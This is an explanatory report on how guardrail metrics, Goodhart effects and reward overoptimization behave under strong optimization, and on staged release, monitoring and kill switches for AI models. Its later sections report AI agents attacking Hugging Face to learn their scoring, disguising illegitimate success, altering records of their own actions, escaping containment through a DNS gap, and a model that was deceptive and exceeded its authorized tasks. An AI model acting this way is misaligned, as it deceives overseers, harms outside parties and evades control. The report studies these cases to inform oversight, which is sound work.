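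Zhang and colleagues propose a new state called `CALIBRATION_REQUIRED`, which would hold a promising candidate until repeated runs had measured the noise and confirmed the gain. The baseline would stay the same in the meantime. Engineers call this failing closed, because the system stops when it lacks the information it needs. The proposal directly addresses the fault but would take more computing time, and NetEase has not yet tested it.

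Losses in guardrail metrics can accumulate in the same way, because the code compares each candidate with the latest baseline. About 31 of the kept changes were in one feed. If each had lowered a protected metric by an allowed 0.0005, the total loss would be about 0.016, with no violation recorded. A second check against the original baseline would detect the accumulated loss.

NetEase's engineers still choose which of the ratchet's candidates enter live tests, and people decide in a launch review which ones all users get. Nine of these reviews reported gains, including eight in which users spent 1.0 to 1.7 percent more time on content. These results suggest that some of the offline progress was real, but the reviews include no confidence intervals, and the records don't show how many other candidates failed in live tests.

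### Meta's noise check

Meta's search agents checked for noise in each round. The software trained about seven candidates alongside a "variance probe", a run that shows how much results vary by chance. A candidate's prediction error had to be at least 0.0005 lower than the probe's. Over 31 days, the agents completed 1,097 candidate runs and accepted 325.

The check was fairly weak. Li and colleagues based the margin on the average difference between earlier probe runs. If those differences follow a normal distribution around zero, a useless change would exceed their average size about 21 percent of the time. One unlucky probe could also make all seven candidates in a round look good. Li and colleagues therefore call the 325 acceptances search decisions and acknowledge that some retained changes made the score worse.

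The final comparison is much more convincing. The finished model's combined error was 0.0224 lower than the original's, about 45 times the margin for a single change. Engineers then tested the finished model on live users, and searches rose by 0.23 percent, with a margin of error of 0.15 percentage points. Luck in the earlier offline runs could not inflate a result measured on new data, so this test is good evidence that the agents improved the metric. Testing only the finished model on live users also left far fewer chances for a false win.

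### More tests produce more false wins

Kuaishou's funnel illustrates how running many live tests can produce false wins. Suppose each of its 100 launched changes had a 2.5 percent chance of appearing to succeed if it had no effect. If about 90 had no effect, about two of the ten successes would be noise (90 × 0.025 = 2.25). This is not an estimate of Kuaishou's actual error rate. The company also requires a minimum effect and checks guardrails, which should remove some false wins.

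If the quality of ideas stays the same, running ten times as many tests produces ten times as many wins, both real and false. The share of wins that are false rises only if agents also test weaker ideas. The next table, another illustration, assumes 80 percent power and a 2.5 percent false-positive rate.

| | By hand | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Live tests per year | 520 | 5,200 |
| Changes that truly help | 20% | 5% |
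| Real wins | 83 | 208 |
| False wins | 10 | 124 |
| Share of wins that are false | 11% | 37% |

The agents find two and a half times as many real improvements, but they also produce 12 times as many false ones.

Guardrails have the same problem. Suppose 4 percent of changes lower a guardrail metric by exactly the tolerated margin. A non-inferiority test wrongly passes one in 20 of them, which is about one change a year when people run the experiments by hand and ten a year when agents run them.

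*RecSys Factory* (2026) discusses this risk more openly than most papers. It describes agents that read live test results from three businesses but don't run the tests. In one business, the reported gains ranged from 10 to 31 percent across one set of user groups and from 14 to 45 percent across another. The paper gives no confidence intervals for the individual groups and doesn't correct for the number of groups.

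The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a planned addition in the paper, limits the expected share of accepted wins that are false. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. To accept ten wins among 100 tests with a 5 percent limit, the tenth-smallest p-value must be no more than 10/100 × 5 percent, or 0.5 percent. Accepting ten wins among more tests would require a smaller p-value.

Repeating the winning tests on new users is simpler. In the example above, the agents would repeat 332 tests, adding only about 6 percent to the yearly total. If the repeat tests had the same power and error rate as the originals, false wins would fall from 124 to about three, though about 42 real improvements would fail the second test. That trade-off is reasonable when agents can generate new ideas so easily. At NetEase, the language model costs only 3 to 4 yuan per experiment, so live traffic and computing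 power are much scarcer than ideas.

### What the companies report about harm

No one can rank these agents by their published gains. Tian, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoRSE* that companies test their agents in private systems that outsiders can't compare. The reports also differ widely in what they disclose about guardrails.

| System | Guardrail results | Main target | What the target can miss |
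|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | None reported | Unnamed company metrics | Outsiders can't tell |
| AgentX | Small losses in one early version | Time in the app | Time that people regret |
| A/B Agent | Four metrics, with intervals | Sales | Purchases that people regret |
| AutoLR | Some offline vetoes, from one feed | Reach, viewing time and views | Whether people valued what they saw |
| MLE Agents | Search suggestions took longer to appear | Number of searches | Searches that people repeat because the first one failed |

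Li and colleagues give the clearest account of a guardrail metric getting worse. The new search model made the page appear more slowly, and the company accepted this in exchange for more engagement. They don't report how much slower the page became, so readers can't judge whether the extra engagement justified the delay. They explain that the agents didn't raise the problem because the agents' objective measured only prediction quality. If it had included speed, the agents could have searched for faster models.

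The gain in searches is also ambiguous. Bing's faulty experiment raised queries by 10 percent because people couldn't find what they wanted. Meta's other engagement metrics improved, which makes that explanation less likely here, but a measure of successful searches would be more informative.

In one Kuaishou experiment, the agents gave more weight to videos that people share, save or replay. The first version slightly reduced the number of active devices, usage among people aged 18 to 30, and the variety of videos people watched. The evaluation agent concluded that the signal also favored low-quality viral videos. The agents then counted only values above a quality threshold and adjusted the weight according to each user's activity. The second version increased viewing time by 0.071 percent. *AgentX* describes the user-experience guardrails as stable but gives no new figures for active devices,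 usage among young adults or video variety.

None of the reports gives results from a holdout that lasted months. Meta's test ran for just over a week, and Kuaishou's three-week trial of its agents couldn't have revealed harms that develop slowly. YouTube's agents aim for long-term satisfaction, but Wang and colleagues don't report whether the gains lasted.

This gap matters especially when agents can change the reward. In AutoRSE's offline benchmark, agents improved recommendation models mostly by adjusting settings, changing training methods and combining models. These changes help models meet an existing goal more effectively. YouTube's agent can also change the goal, based on signals that predict engagement over days or weeks. Keeping a holdout group on the old reward for several months would show whether people still use and value the service more under the new one.

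## Metric constraints under stronger optimization

An AI agent that runs thousands of tests, or rewrites the reward, searches much harder than a product team, so a guardrail that worked for the team can fail for the agent even with the same threshold and statistics.

### A model with one unit of effort

Suppose the video app has one unit of effort to divide among viewing time (the target metric), visits (the guardrail metric) and how people feel about their evening afterwards, which is an unmeasured outcome. If the shares are a, g and u, the company's rule is

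maximize a, subject to g ≥ 0.3 and a + g + u = 1

Any effort spent on u could go to a instead, so the optimum is a = 0.7, g = 0.3 and u = 0. A weak search tries fewer changes and stops before reaching this optimum. To compare the results, suppose the total benefit to users is √a + √g + √u, so increasing a share adds more benefit when that share is small.

| | Target | Guardrail | Unmeasured outcome | Benefit to users |
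|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.71 |
| Weak search | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.73 |
| Stronger search | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.64 |
| Full optimum | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.38 |

The weak search leaves users slightly better off, and the stronger ones leave them worse off. The guardrail metric is 0.3 in all three cases, so it does not detect the harm. The harm accelerates as the unmeasured outcome falls. The first 0.1 reduction makes users worse off by 0.08, and the last 0.1 reduction makes them worse off by 0.32.

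Tightening the guardrail doesn't help the unmeasured outcome. With a floor of 0.5 for visits, the optimum is 0.5 for viewing time, 0.5 for visits and still 0 for the unmeasured outcome, so the extra protection for visits only reduces viewing time.

The model exaggerates the conflict by fixing the total effort. A faster feed can improve all three outcomes at once, and many real product changes do. But an optimizer eventually runs out of such improvements, and after that it can only improve the target by making something else worse.

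### When an incomplete objective becomes harmful

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more general result. In its model, a person values L attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that includes only J of them (J < L). The attributes all depend on the same limited resources, and each has a minimum level.

If the robot's optimization settles at some state, every attribute missing from the objective has fallen to its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective.

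That may be tolerable if the minimum is harmless. The main theorem covers the cases where it isn't. Pick any level of welfare, however low. If the minimum of even one omitted attribute is low enough, optimization eventually pushes the person's welfare below that level, whatever method the robot uses. The theorem assumes that:

- More of any attribute is better for the person but uses up resources.
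- The objective never changes, and the robot eventually pushes it as high as resources allow.
- For every level of welfare, the possible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse.

In this model, a guardrail raises the minimum for one attribute. One omitted attribute with a low minimum is enough for the theorem to apply, so a company could set guardrails on every other attribute and still do serious harm.

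Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a feed with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Welfare is the sum of the four attributes. No attribute can go below zero, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. If diversity and well-being start at 6 and the other two at about 3.7, welfare starts at 19.5. An optimizer that raises only revenue and engagement quality can first lift welfare to its maximum of 20, with all four attributes at 5. If it continues to its own optimum, revenue and engagement quality reach 7.1, diversity and well-being fall to zero, and welfare falls to 14.1.

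Complete optimization is the model's least realistic assumption for today's products, since few teams push a metric to its limit. The model also leaves out cases where one attribute supports another. For example, if diverse videos keep people subscribed, optimizing for revenue would tend to preserve some diversity.

One remedy is to limit the robot's impact by holding every omitted attribute at its starting level. Any gain in the objective is then a real gain. In the effort model, holding u at 0.4 gives a = 0.3 and g = 0.3, which leaves users slightly better off than the current version does. This is hard because the robot has to avoid changing things that nobody has listed.

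The other remedy is to keep updating the objective. At regular intervals, the person rebuilds it from the J attributes that currently add the most welfare per unit of resources. If the robot doesn't waste resources, gains in the new objective are real gains as long as the world stays close to its current state. This requires

speed of change × time between updates ≤ size of the safe region

If agents change a product ten times as fast, people have to review the objective ten times as often. They also have to know how much each attribute the objective omits matters, so a company would need to measure those attributes at least occasionally.

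### Goodhart's law and selection on noise

These results are related to Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this happens.

The mildest is selection on noise, or regressional Goodhart. Suppose a proxy P equals the true value X plus independent noise Z that averages zero. If both follow normal distributions, the expected true value of an option that scores p is

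E[X | P = p] = μ + (p − μ) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

where μ is the average true value. This is the same shrinkage that corrects the winner's curse. If X and Z vary equally, only half of the apparent gain is real, but searching harder still pays. The best-scoring of 100 options has an average true value 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is 2.7 above it.

With other kinds of noise, searching harder can lead to worse choices. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme true values, score and true value can be negatively correlated among the highest-scoring options. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to errors that depend on the true value.

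In an online experiment, one option in 10,000 might have a logging fault that gives it an enormous score even though its true value is average.

| Options tested | Chance that a faulty option wins | Average true gain of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1.8 standard deviations |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% | About 0 |

A team that tests 100 options will probably never trigger a rare logging fault that inflates a metric, but an agent that tests 100,000 will almost certainly select an option that does. Repeating the winning test on new users removes ordinary noise, but it wouldn't expose the fault, which would inflate the second result too.

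### Leaving the range where the proxy was valid

A proxy can also fail when optimization moves beyond the conditions in which the proxy worked. Among answers that people have rated, longer ones may be better, so a model trained on the ratings learns to reward length. An optimizer can then produce answers far longer than anyone wants. This is extremal Goodhart, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as harder to anticipate than selection on noise because behavior can change sharply outside the familiar range.

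The standard early measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Because human ratings are expensive, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its labels for pairs of answers. They then optimized language models against the proxies and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the larger model's score rose and then fell.

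When the optimizer simply picked the highest-scoring of n answers, the true score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the answers have moved from the original model's. The coefficient α reflects the initial benefit, and β reflects how quickly the proxy fails. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β). For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of 24 million would give d = 4 and a true score of zero, no better than a random answer. For reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself, the formula was d(α − β log d).

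Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies and more training data delayed the decline. The size of the model they optimized barely mattered, although they tried only two sizes. But *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which also reviews later evidence, cites research in which more capable agents often achieved higher proxy rewards and lower true rewards, as well as a case in which a larger model overoptimized less. The effect of capability therefore seems to depend on whether a model can find flaws that a weaker one would miss, which larger models don't always do.

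### What recent work adds

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much search a given amount of human feedback can support. They prove that the true gain can't exceed roughly

σ√(2 × min(K, log(pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the permitted KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons between answers. The factor p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

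With 300,000 comparisons and p at 1 percent, log(pM) is about 8. Picking the best of roughly 8,000 answers uses up that allowance, and considering more answers can't raise the limit on the true gain. Collecting 100 times as many comparisons would raise the limit by only about a quarter.

The experiments used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people, and the number of comparisons, M, ranged from 600 to 300,000. The best true gain grew almost exactly in line with √log M. A log M curve fitted nearly as well for the smallest proxy, so the exact formula is uncertain, but under either one additional feedback has sharply diminishing returns.

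Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, address a common reason for trusting a proxy, namely that it has correlated well with the true outcome in the past. If the correlation is r under the system's usual behavior, they show that

true gain ≥ r × (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

Gains are in standard deviations, and χ² measures how far behavior has moved from the usual pattern. When r is 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1.25 guarantee a true gain of at least 0.5. If the proxy gain doubles to 2 but χ² rises to 20, the true gain could be as low as −0.8.

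The correlation may no longer hold if the system starts doing things it never did before. For example, Meta's heart predictions closely matched live results only for chatbots that it had not trained to earn hearts.

Liu and colleagues train a system to do well under the worst true reward consistent with the correlation r. In five simulated environments, this gave better worst-case results than an earlier method that penalized unusual behavior. The protection still depends on estimating r correctly and on the usual behavior covering the situations that matter.

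Small errors in the objective can also have large effects. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that can reach a valuable goal but must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before trying again. If the objective also gives a small reward for a step toward the goal, staying at that step can yield a higher average reward than reaching the goal. A company that rewards viewing time as a step toward loyalty runs the same risk.

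The most pessimistic result is from Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026). They study agents that pursue a fixed objective based only on outcomes and know their environment well enough to find the best plan. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent tends to cause a catastrophe unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people value. Random or simple behavior is safe because causing a catastrophe takes competence. They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results, much as the weak search does in the effort model.

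The theorem is a reason not to rely on a fixed objective as systems become more capable, but it doesn't establish how capable a real system would have to be before relying on one becomes dangerous.

### Training with thresholds

If a proxy is useful only up to a point, engineers can stop rewarding it there. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues tested this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023) by training GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of a conversation. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model approximates people's preferences. This test replaced human ratings with two automatic scores, one for similar wording to a reference reply and one for similar intent.

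They set the thresholds in three steps:

1. They trained models to maximize each score without limits, and regularly evaluated the replies with a separate set of language-quality metrics.
2. They fitted a surface that predicted the evaluation result from the two scores together.
3. They used the highest point on that surface as the pair of thresholds, which they called proxy points.

The two scores were correlated, so these thresholds differed from the ones they found by studying each score alone, and they worked better.

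The best method then kept the model as close as possible to its original version while holding each score at its threshold. Lagrange multipliers adjusted the weight on each score during training. Unlike an ordinary guardrail, this method also stops the target from going too high. In the effort model, a cap of 0.4 on the target would leave 0.3 for the unmeasured outcome if the guardrail stayed at its floor. Staying close to the original model also matters because a cap alone wouldn't determine where the remaining effort goes.

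The constrained models scored higher than conventionally trained ones and remained more stable when training ran three times as long. The thresholds had to be fairly accurate. Setting them 10 percent too low sped up early progress but limited the final result, while 10 percent too high brought back overoptimization.

The researchers used the same evaluation metrics to set the thresholds and to judge the final models, which is an important weakness in the evidence. The comparison was still reasonably fair because they also tuned the conventional models over ten runs, but the results don't show that people would prefer the replies.

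*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the method to a reward model built from a language model and finds the threshold in much the same way. Moskovitz and colleagues could guarantee, under certain conditions, that the average over training would settle at a solution, but not that the final model would. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) provides a guarantee for the final model. However, its constraints are minimum scores from learned reward models, so a model could meet every minimum while exploiting errors in the scores. Some independent measure of what people want is therefore still needed, even with better optimization.

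### Optimizers that model the test

A bandit that chooses between subscription pages can't affect how the company counts subscriptions, but an AI agent with access to code and other computers may be able to learn how its evaluator works and change the result. Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial form of Goodhart's law covers this kind of manipulation. Gao and colleagues did not expect it from their models, which were too weak, and warned that their formulas might no longer hold once models were capable of it.

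By July 2026, OpenAI had run a cybersecurity benchmark with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR examined the agents' messages and reasoning, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers.

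Many of the agents had impossible tasks because of mistakes in the benchmark. They could produce the required answers by other means, but their reasoning showed that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained those answers. They therefore put much of their effort into making an illegitimate success look legitimate, to defeat a check that OpenAI had never run.

At least 20 percent of the agents in METR's dataset showed clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent succeeded in doing so on a small scale. Some activity was missing from the evidence, and the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the incident was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. The case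 is strong evidence that agents can put sustained effort into defeating an evaluation, but it doesn't show how often ordinary agents would do so.

The effort model can include this possibility. Let t be the effort an agent spends on falsifying the guardrail metric, and suppose each unit of t raises the reported value by k units. The constraint becomes

g + kt ≥ 0.3, with a + g + u + t = 1

If k is less than 1, improving the real outcome takes less effort than falsifying the metric, so the agent has no reason to cheat. If k is 5, the optimum is to spend 0.06 on falsification, 0.94 on the target, and nothing on the guardrail or the unmeasured outcome. The reported guardrail value is still exactly 0.3. A weak optimizer that can't find a way to falsify the metric behaves as if k were zero, so testing the guardrail on it doesn't show how the guardrail will work against a stronger optimizer that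 can.

A stricter rule can therefore backfire if it makes complying harder but leaves falsification easy. Engineers can make falsification harder by denying the agent access to the measurement system.

### More guardrails

Adding a guardrail works well when a company knows what its metrics are missing. If the video app could measure how people feel about their evening and set a floor of 0.3 on it, the optimum in the effort model would be 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Users would be slightly better off than they are now, even under the strongest search.

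*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) applies the same idea to training. It uses several reward models, so that an answer that exploits an error in one may still score badly on another. This helps when the models make different mistakes. If they all learned from people who preferred long answers, they would all overrate length.

Adding guardrails can't guarantee safety under strong optimization, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies even when the metrics omit only one thing that matters. Each added guardrail also makes a harmless change more likely to fail a check. Companies should use guardrails for the most important known harms and assume that they have missed others.

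### Held-back metrics

A company can keep some metrics out of the objective and use them only for evaluation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises developers to check a trained model with held-out human judgments, adversarial prompts and safety tests, because a high reward score isn't enough.

This test is a good way to detect overoptimization, but it becomes less reliable with repeated use. As with guardrail tests, if engineers keep training new versions until one passes, a harmful version may pass by chance. The engineers have then optimized against the test even though the training software never used it. They can reduce this problem by limiting the number of attempts or by collecting new evaluation data for each one.

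Secrecy offers less protection against agents that try to infer how an evaluation works. The agents in OpenAI's benchmark based their guess about the extra check on a published paper. They were wrong about OpenAI's setup, but other agents could guess correctly.

### Limits on search

Of these defenses, only stopping early can reduce a harm nobody has identified. In the effort model, the weak search protects the unmeasured outcome by leaving some effort on it. For language models, the usual way to limit optimization is to penalize KL divergence from the original model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty acted much like stopping training early, and it didn't improve the true score a model reached at a given divergence.

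Choosing a limit on KL divergence is difficult. Reinforcement learning used far more of it than picking the best of n answers did for the same amount of optimization, so a limit that suits one method may be wrong for another. A small, well-targeted change can also greatly alter behavior while barely affecting the divergence. Engineers need some measure of the true outcome to know when to stop. If they stop too soon, they lose real improvements.

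Companies could instead limit the number of tests an agent runs, the size of each change, or the parts of the product it may alter. These limits are easier to enforce, but there is no proof that they guarantee a given level of user welfare.

### Human judgment

People can notice harms that aren't on any list, as some of OpenAI's testers did with GPT-4o. They can also supply fresh feedback as a model changes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining reward models on new feedback slows overoptimization, with diminishing benefits. Its source is a formula from Gao and colleagues, in which dividing training into k rounds raises the final true score by

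βd × log k

Going from one round to ten adds as much as going from ten to 100. Gao and colleagues derived this formula from simplifying assumptions and did not test it with repeated rounds of feedback.

Human ratings are also a proxy for what people want. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. More ratings of the same kind would have reinforced the trick, but a view from another angle could have exposed it. Reviewers therefore need information that the optimizer doesn't control, such as independent logs or what happens to users months later.

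The amount of material also makes review difficult. In METR's investigation, three people had six days on site to examine more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis. A company can review a random sample thoroughly, but rare harms may not appear in it. If reviewers can't keep up with the changes an agent makes, slowing the agent down will often help more than asking the reviewers to read faster.

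## Staged release and stop controls for AI models

In 2026, OpenAI twice paused the training of advanced models, shelved a planned release and announced a central system for stopping its research agents. These measures resemble the launch gates, ramp-ups and kill switches used in online experiments. One large difference is that an AI agent can harm outsiders during training, before it has any users.

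| Tool | In a web experiment | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Launch gate | Guardrail metrics must stay within their margins | The model must pass safety tests, with safeguards to match its abilities |
| Ramp-up | A growing share of users gets the change | Research, then staff use, then public release |
| Automatic stop | Software turns off a feature when a metric falls sharply | Software cuts off a model's output when a monitor detects misbehavior |
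| Holdout | Some users keep the old version for months | No close equivalent |

### Gates that add safeguards and gates that block

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. For a model that reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, and the company's leaders, who also have commercial reasons to launch, can approve or reject the recommendations. A board committee oversees the process.

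A model that crosses a capability threshold can still be released with stronger safeguards, unlike a feed that fails a veto rule. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes the first example at the Critical level. With the right tools, the Astra model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The rating required stronger safeguards for Astra but didn't rule out its release.

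In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, Reuters (2026) says that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Safety chief Saachi Jain said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorized. OpenAI had launched its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 despite its testers' doubts, so the Astra decision is evidence that safety results can now stop a launch there.

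Outsiders can't tell how close OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout was. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight of such choices. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may leave the cause of the failures in place. Passing those tests is little evidence that a later version has been fixed unless it also does well on new ones.

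OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should also have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries.

Like a non-inferiority test, a safety case starts from the assumption of harm, so the model is considered dangerous until there is evidence that it isn't. But a safety case has no known error rate, and it can fail because its authors didn't anticipate what went wrong. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and doubts they can soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

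### From research to staff to the public

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. According to a Japanese account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), both the model and its safeguards undergo a safety review before each move to the next stage.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
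| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, in their ordinary work | Alignment, classifiers that block dangerous actions, monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organizations | Alignment, classifiers, investigations after the fact |

OpenAI doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it trains frontier models with no internet connection, behind three barriers: a sandbox that restricts each model's permissions, a virtual machine that separates the job from the underlying computer, and a network boundary around the whole cluster. OpenAI continually uses teams of its strongest models to attempt breakouts so engineers can find the gaps.

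Internal deployment exposes few people to the model but greatly extends the model's access, which now includes the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI treats this as a major change in risk. When a web company moves a feature from 1 to 10 percent of users, the feature stays the same, so the first step is a fair guide to the second. But a model's good behavior in a sandbox doesn't establish how it will behave with a live network connection. OpenAI tries to learn more about this beforehand by using the new model to replay recorded coding sessions before staff get access to it.

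Releasing a model publicly gives access to people who want to misuse it. OpenAI limits some of its strongest cybersecurity and biology capabilities to vetted experts. These experts are safer first users than the random sample in a web ramp-up, but for the same reason their behavior reveals little about what an attacker would try.

Companies surveyed by the Future of Life Institute (2025) also gave different answers about whether external safety tests finished before or after broad internal deployment.

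*Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes a commitment by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. This delay prevents a new model from immediately improving its successor and gives researchers some time to study it. Amodei acknowledges that 14 days is short. The commitment also doesn't require the model to achieve any particular result, so by itself the delay could end with the main questions still open, as could LinkedIn's seven-day limit on a ramp-up decision.

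### An automatic stop that failed

On September 20, 2026, during a training task that involved searching for information, an OpenAI agent found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns web names into network addresses. It used the gap to send a question to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

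OpenAI suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and blocked the route at two independent layers. It also decided not to resume training that model and planned a new run instead. Returning an AI model to a state its developers trust may therefore take far longer than turning off a feature flag.

In November, the company described a faster stop. OpenAI's *Control Room* presents a central system that tracks research jobs and halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the steps:

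1. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training.
2. If it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's ID to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks for model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions, and OpenAI is working to eliminate this delay. The check is part of the shared infrastructure, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop into an experiment.

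If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software rejects every request. Airbnb's configuration system instead keeps services running on their last good settings. Both choices are reasonable, because an outage at a booking site immediately costs customers and hosts money, while a halted research job mostly wastes computing time.

The September run continued for up to 168 minutes (15 + 3 + 150) between the first misbehavior and the manual stop. With a working 35-second stop triggered right after the alert, that time would have been under 16 minutes, about 90 percent less, and almost all of it would have been detection. OpenAI has run 10,000 agents together on a single mathematics problem. If each agent acted once every ten seconds, together they would take 35,000 actions during a 35-second stop and 900,000 during 15 minutes of detection, so faster monitoring would now help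 far more than a faster switch.

Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and public services have separate arrangements. Control Room can stop only models that depend on OpenAI's infrastructure for their output, so it couldn't stop a stolen copy of a model or a program that an agent had already planted on someone else's server.

*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) describes a draft code under which Microsoft's models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. Unlike a video feed, an agent pursuing a goal might resist its kill switch, so training models to accept shutdown is worthwhile. But the rule, like a guardrail in a prompt, works only if the model follows it, so a developer still needs a way to stop the model that doesn't depend on its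 cooperation.

### Pausing for what the next model might do

A company can also halt work before anything goes wrong with the model. Many developers promise in their policies to stop development if dangerous capabilities appear before the protections are ready, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

OpenAI's first pause of 2026 was partly of this kind. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, cites the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest model intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold.

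Web companies rarely stop all their experiments when one fails, because the next feature usually has little to do with the last. Successive AI models share training methods and infrastructure, so a failure in one is stronger evidence about the others. A developer that pauses also risks falling behind competitors that carry on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, summarizes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the company will hold back further scaling on its own as needed, but that it can't solve the problem alone and that enforcing formal safety standards will take international coordination.

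### The break-in and the four assumptions

Online experiments rely on the assumptions that harm will show up in a metric, that it will show up soon, that it will stay small when few people are exposed, and that it can be undone. AI agents make all four assumptions less reliable. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face most clearly contradicts the assumption that limiting exposure keeps harm small.

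OpenAI's agents launched an attack from an internal test, and the model that mainly drove it had no customers. LinkedIn's risk formula depends on the share of users exposed, so it would have rated this model's risk at the minimum. The harm depended instead on how many agents ran at once and what they could reach. TechSpot also reports that Anthropic's agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organizations.

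A ramp-up for agents could raise those quantities in steps, starting with a few agents, short runs and no network access. This would limit the damage from many faults, but a small trial may not predict the results of a large one. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, told the Science Media Centre that testing each agent alone isn't always enough, because his group found that the number of interacting agents can change the outcome. Web engineers face a milder version of this problem when servers fail only under full load.

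Whether a metric shows harm depends partly on the model. A crash counter records a crash whatever feature caused it, but OpenAI's monitors rely heavily on models writing down their reasoning. The company says a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't. There was also a conventional warning sign in July. The internal software service the agents were using to pass messages became unstable and went down on July 4, and OpenAI began its security response the next day.

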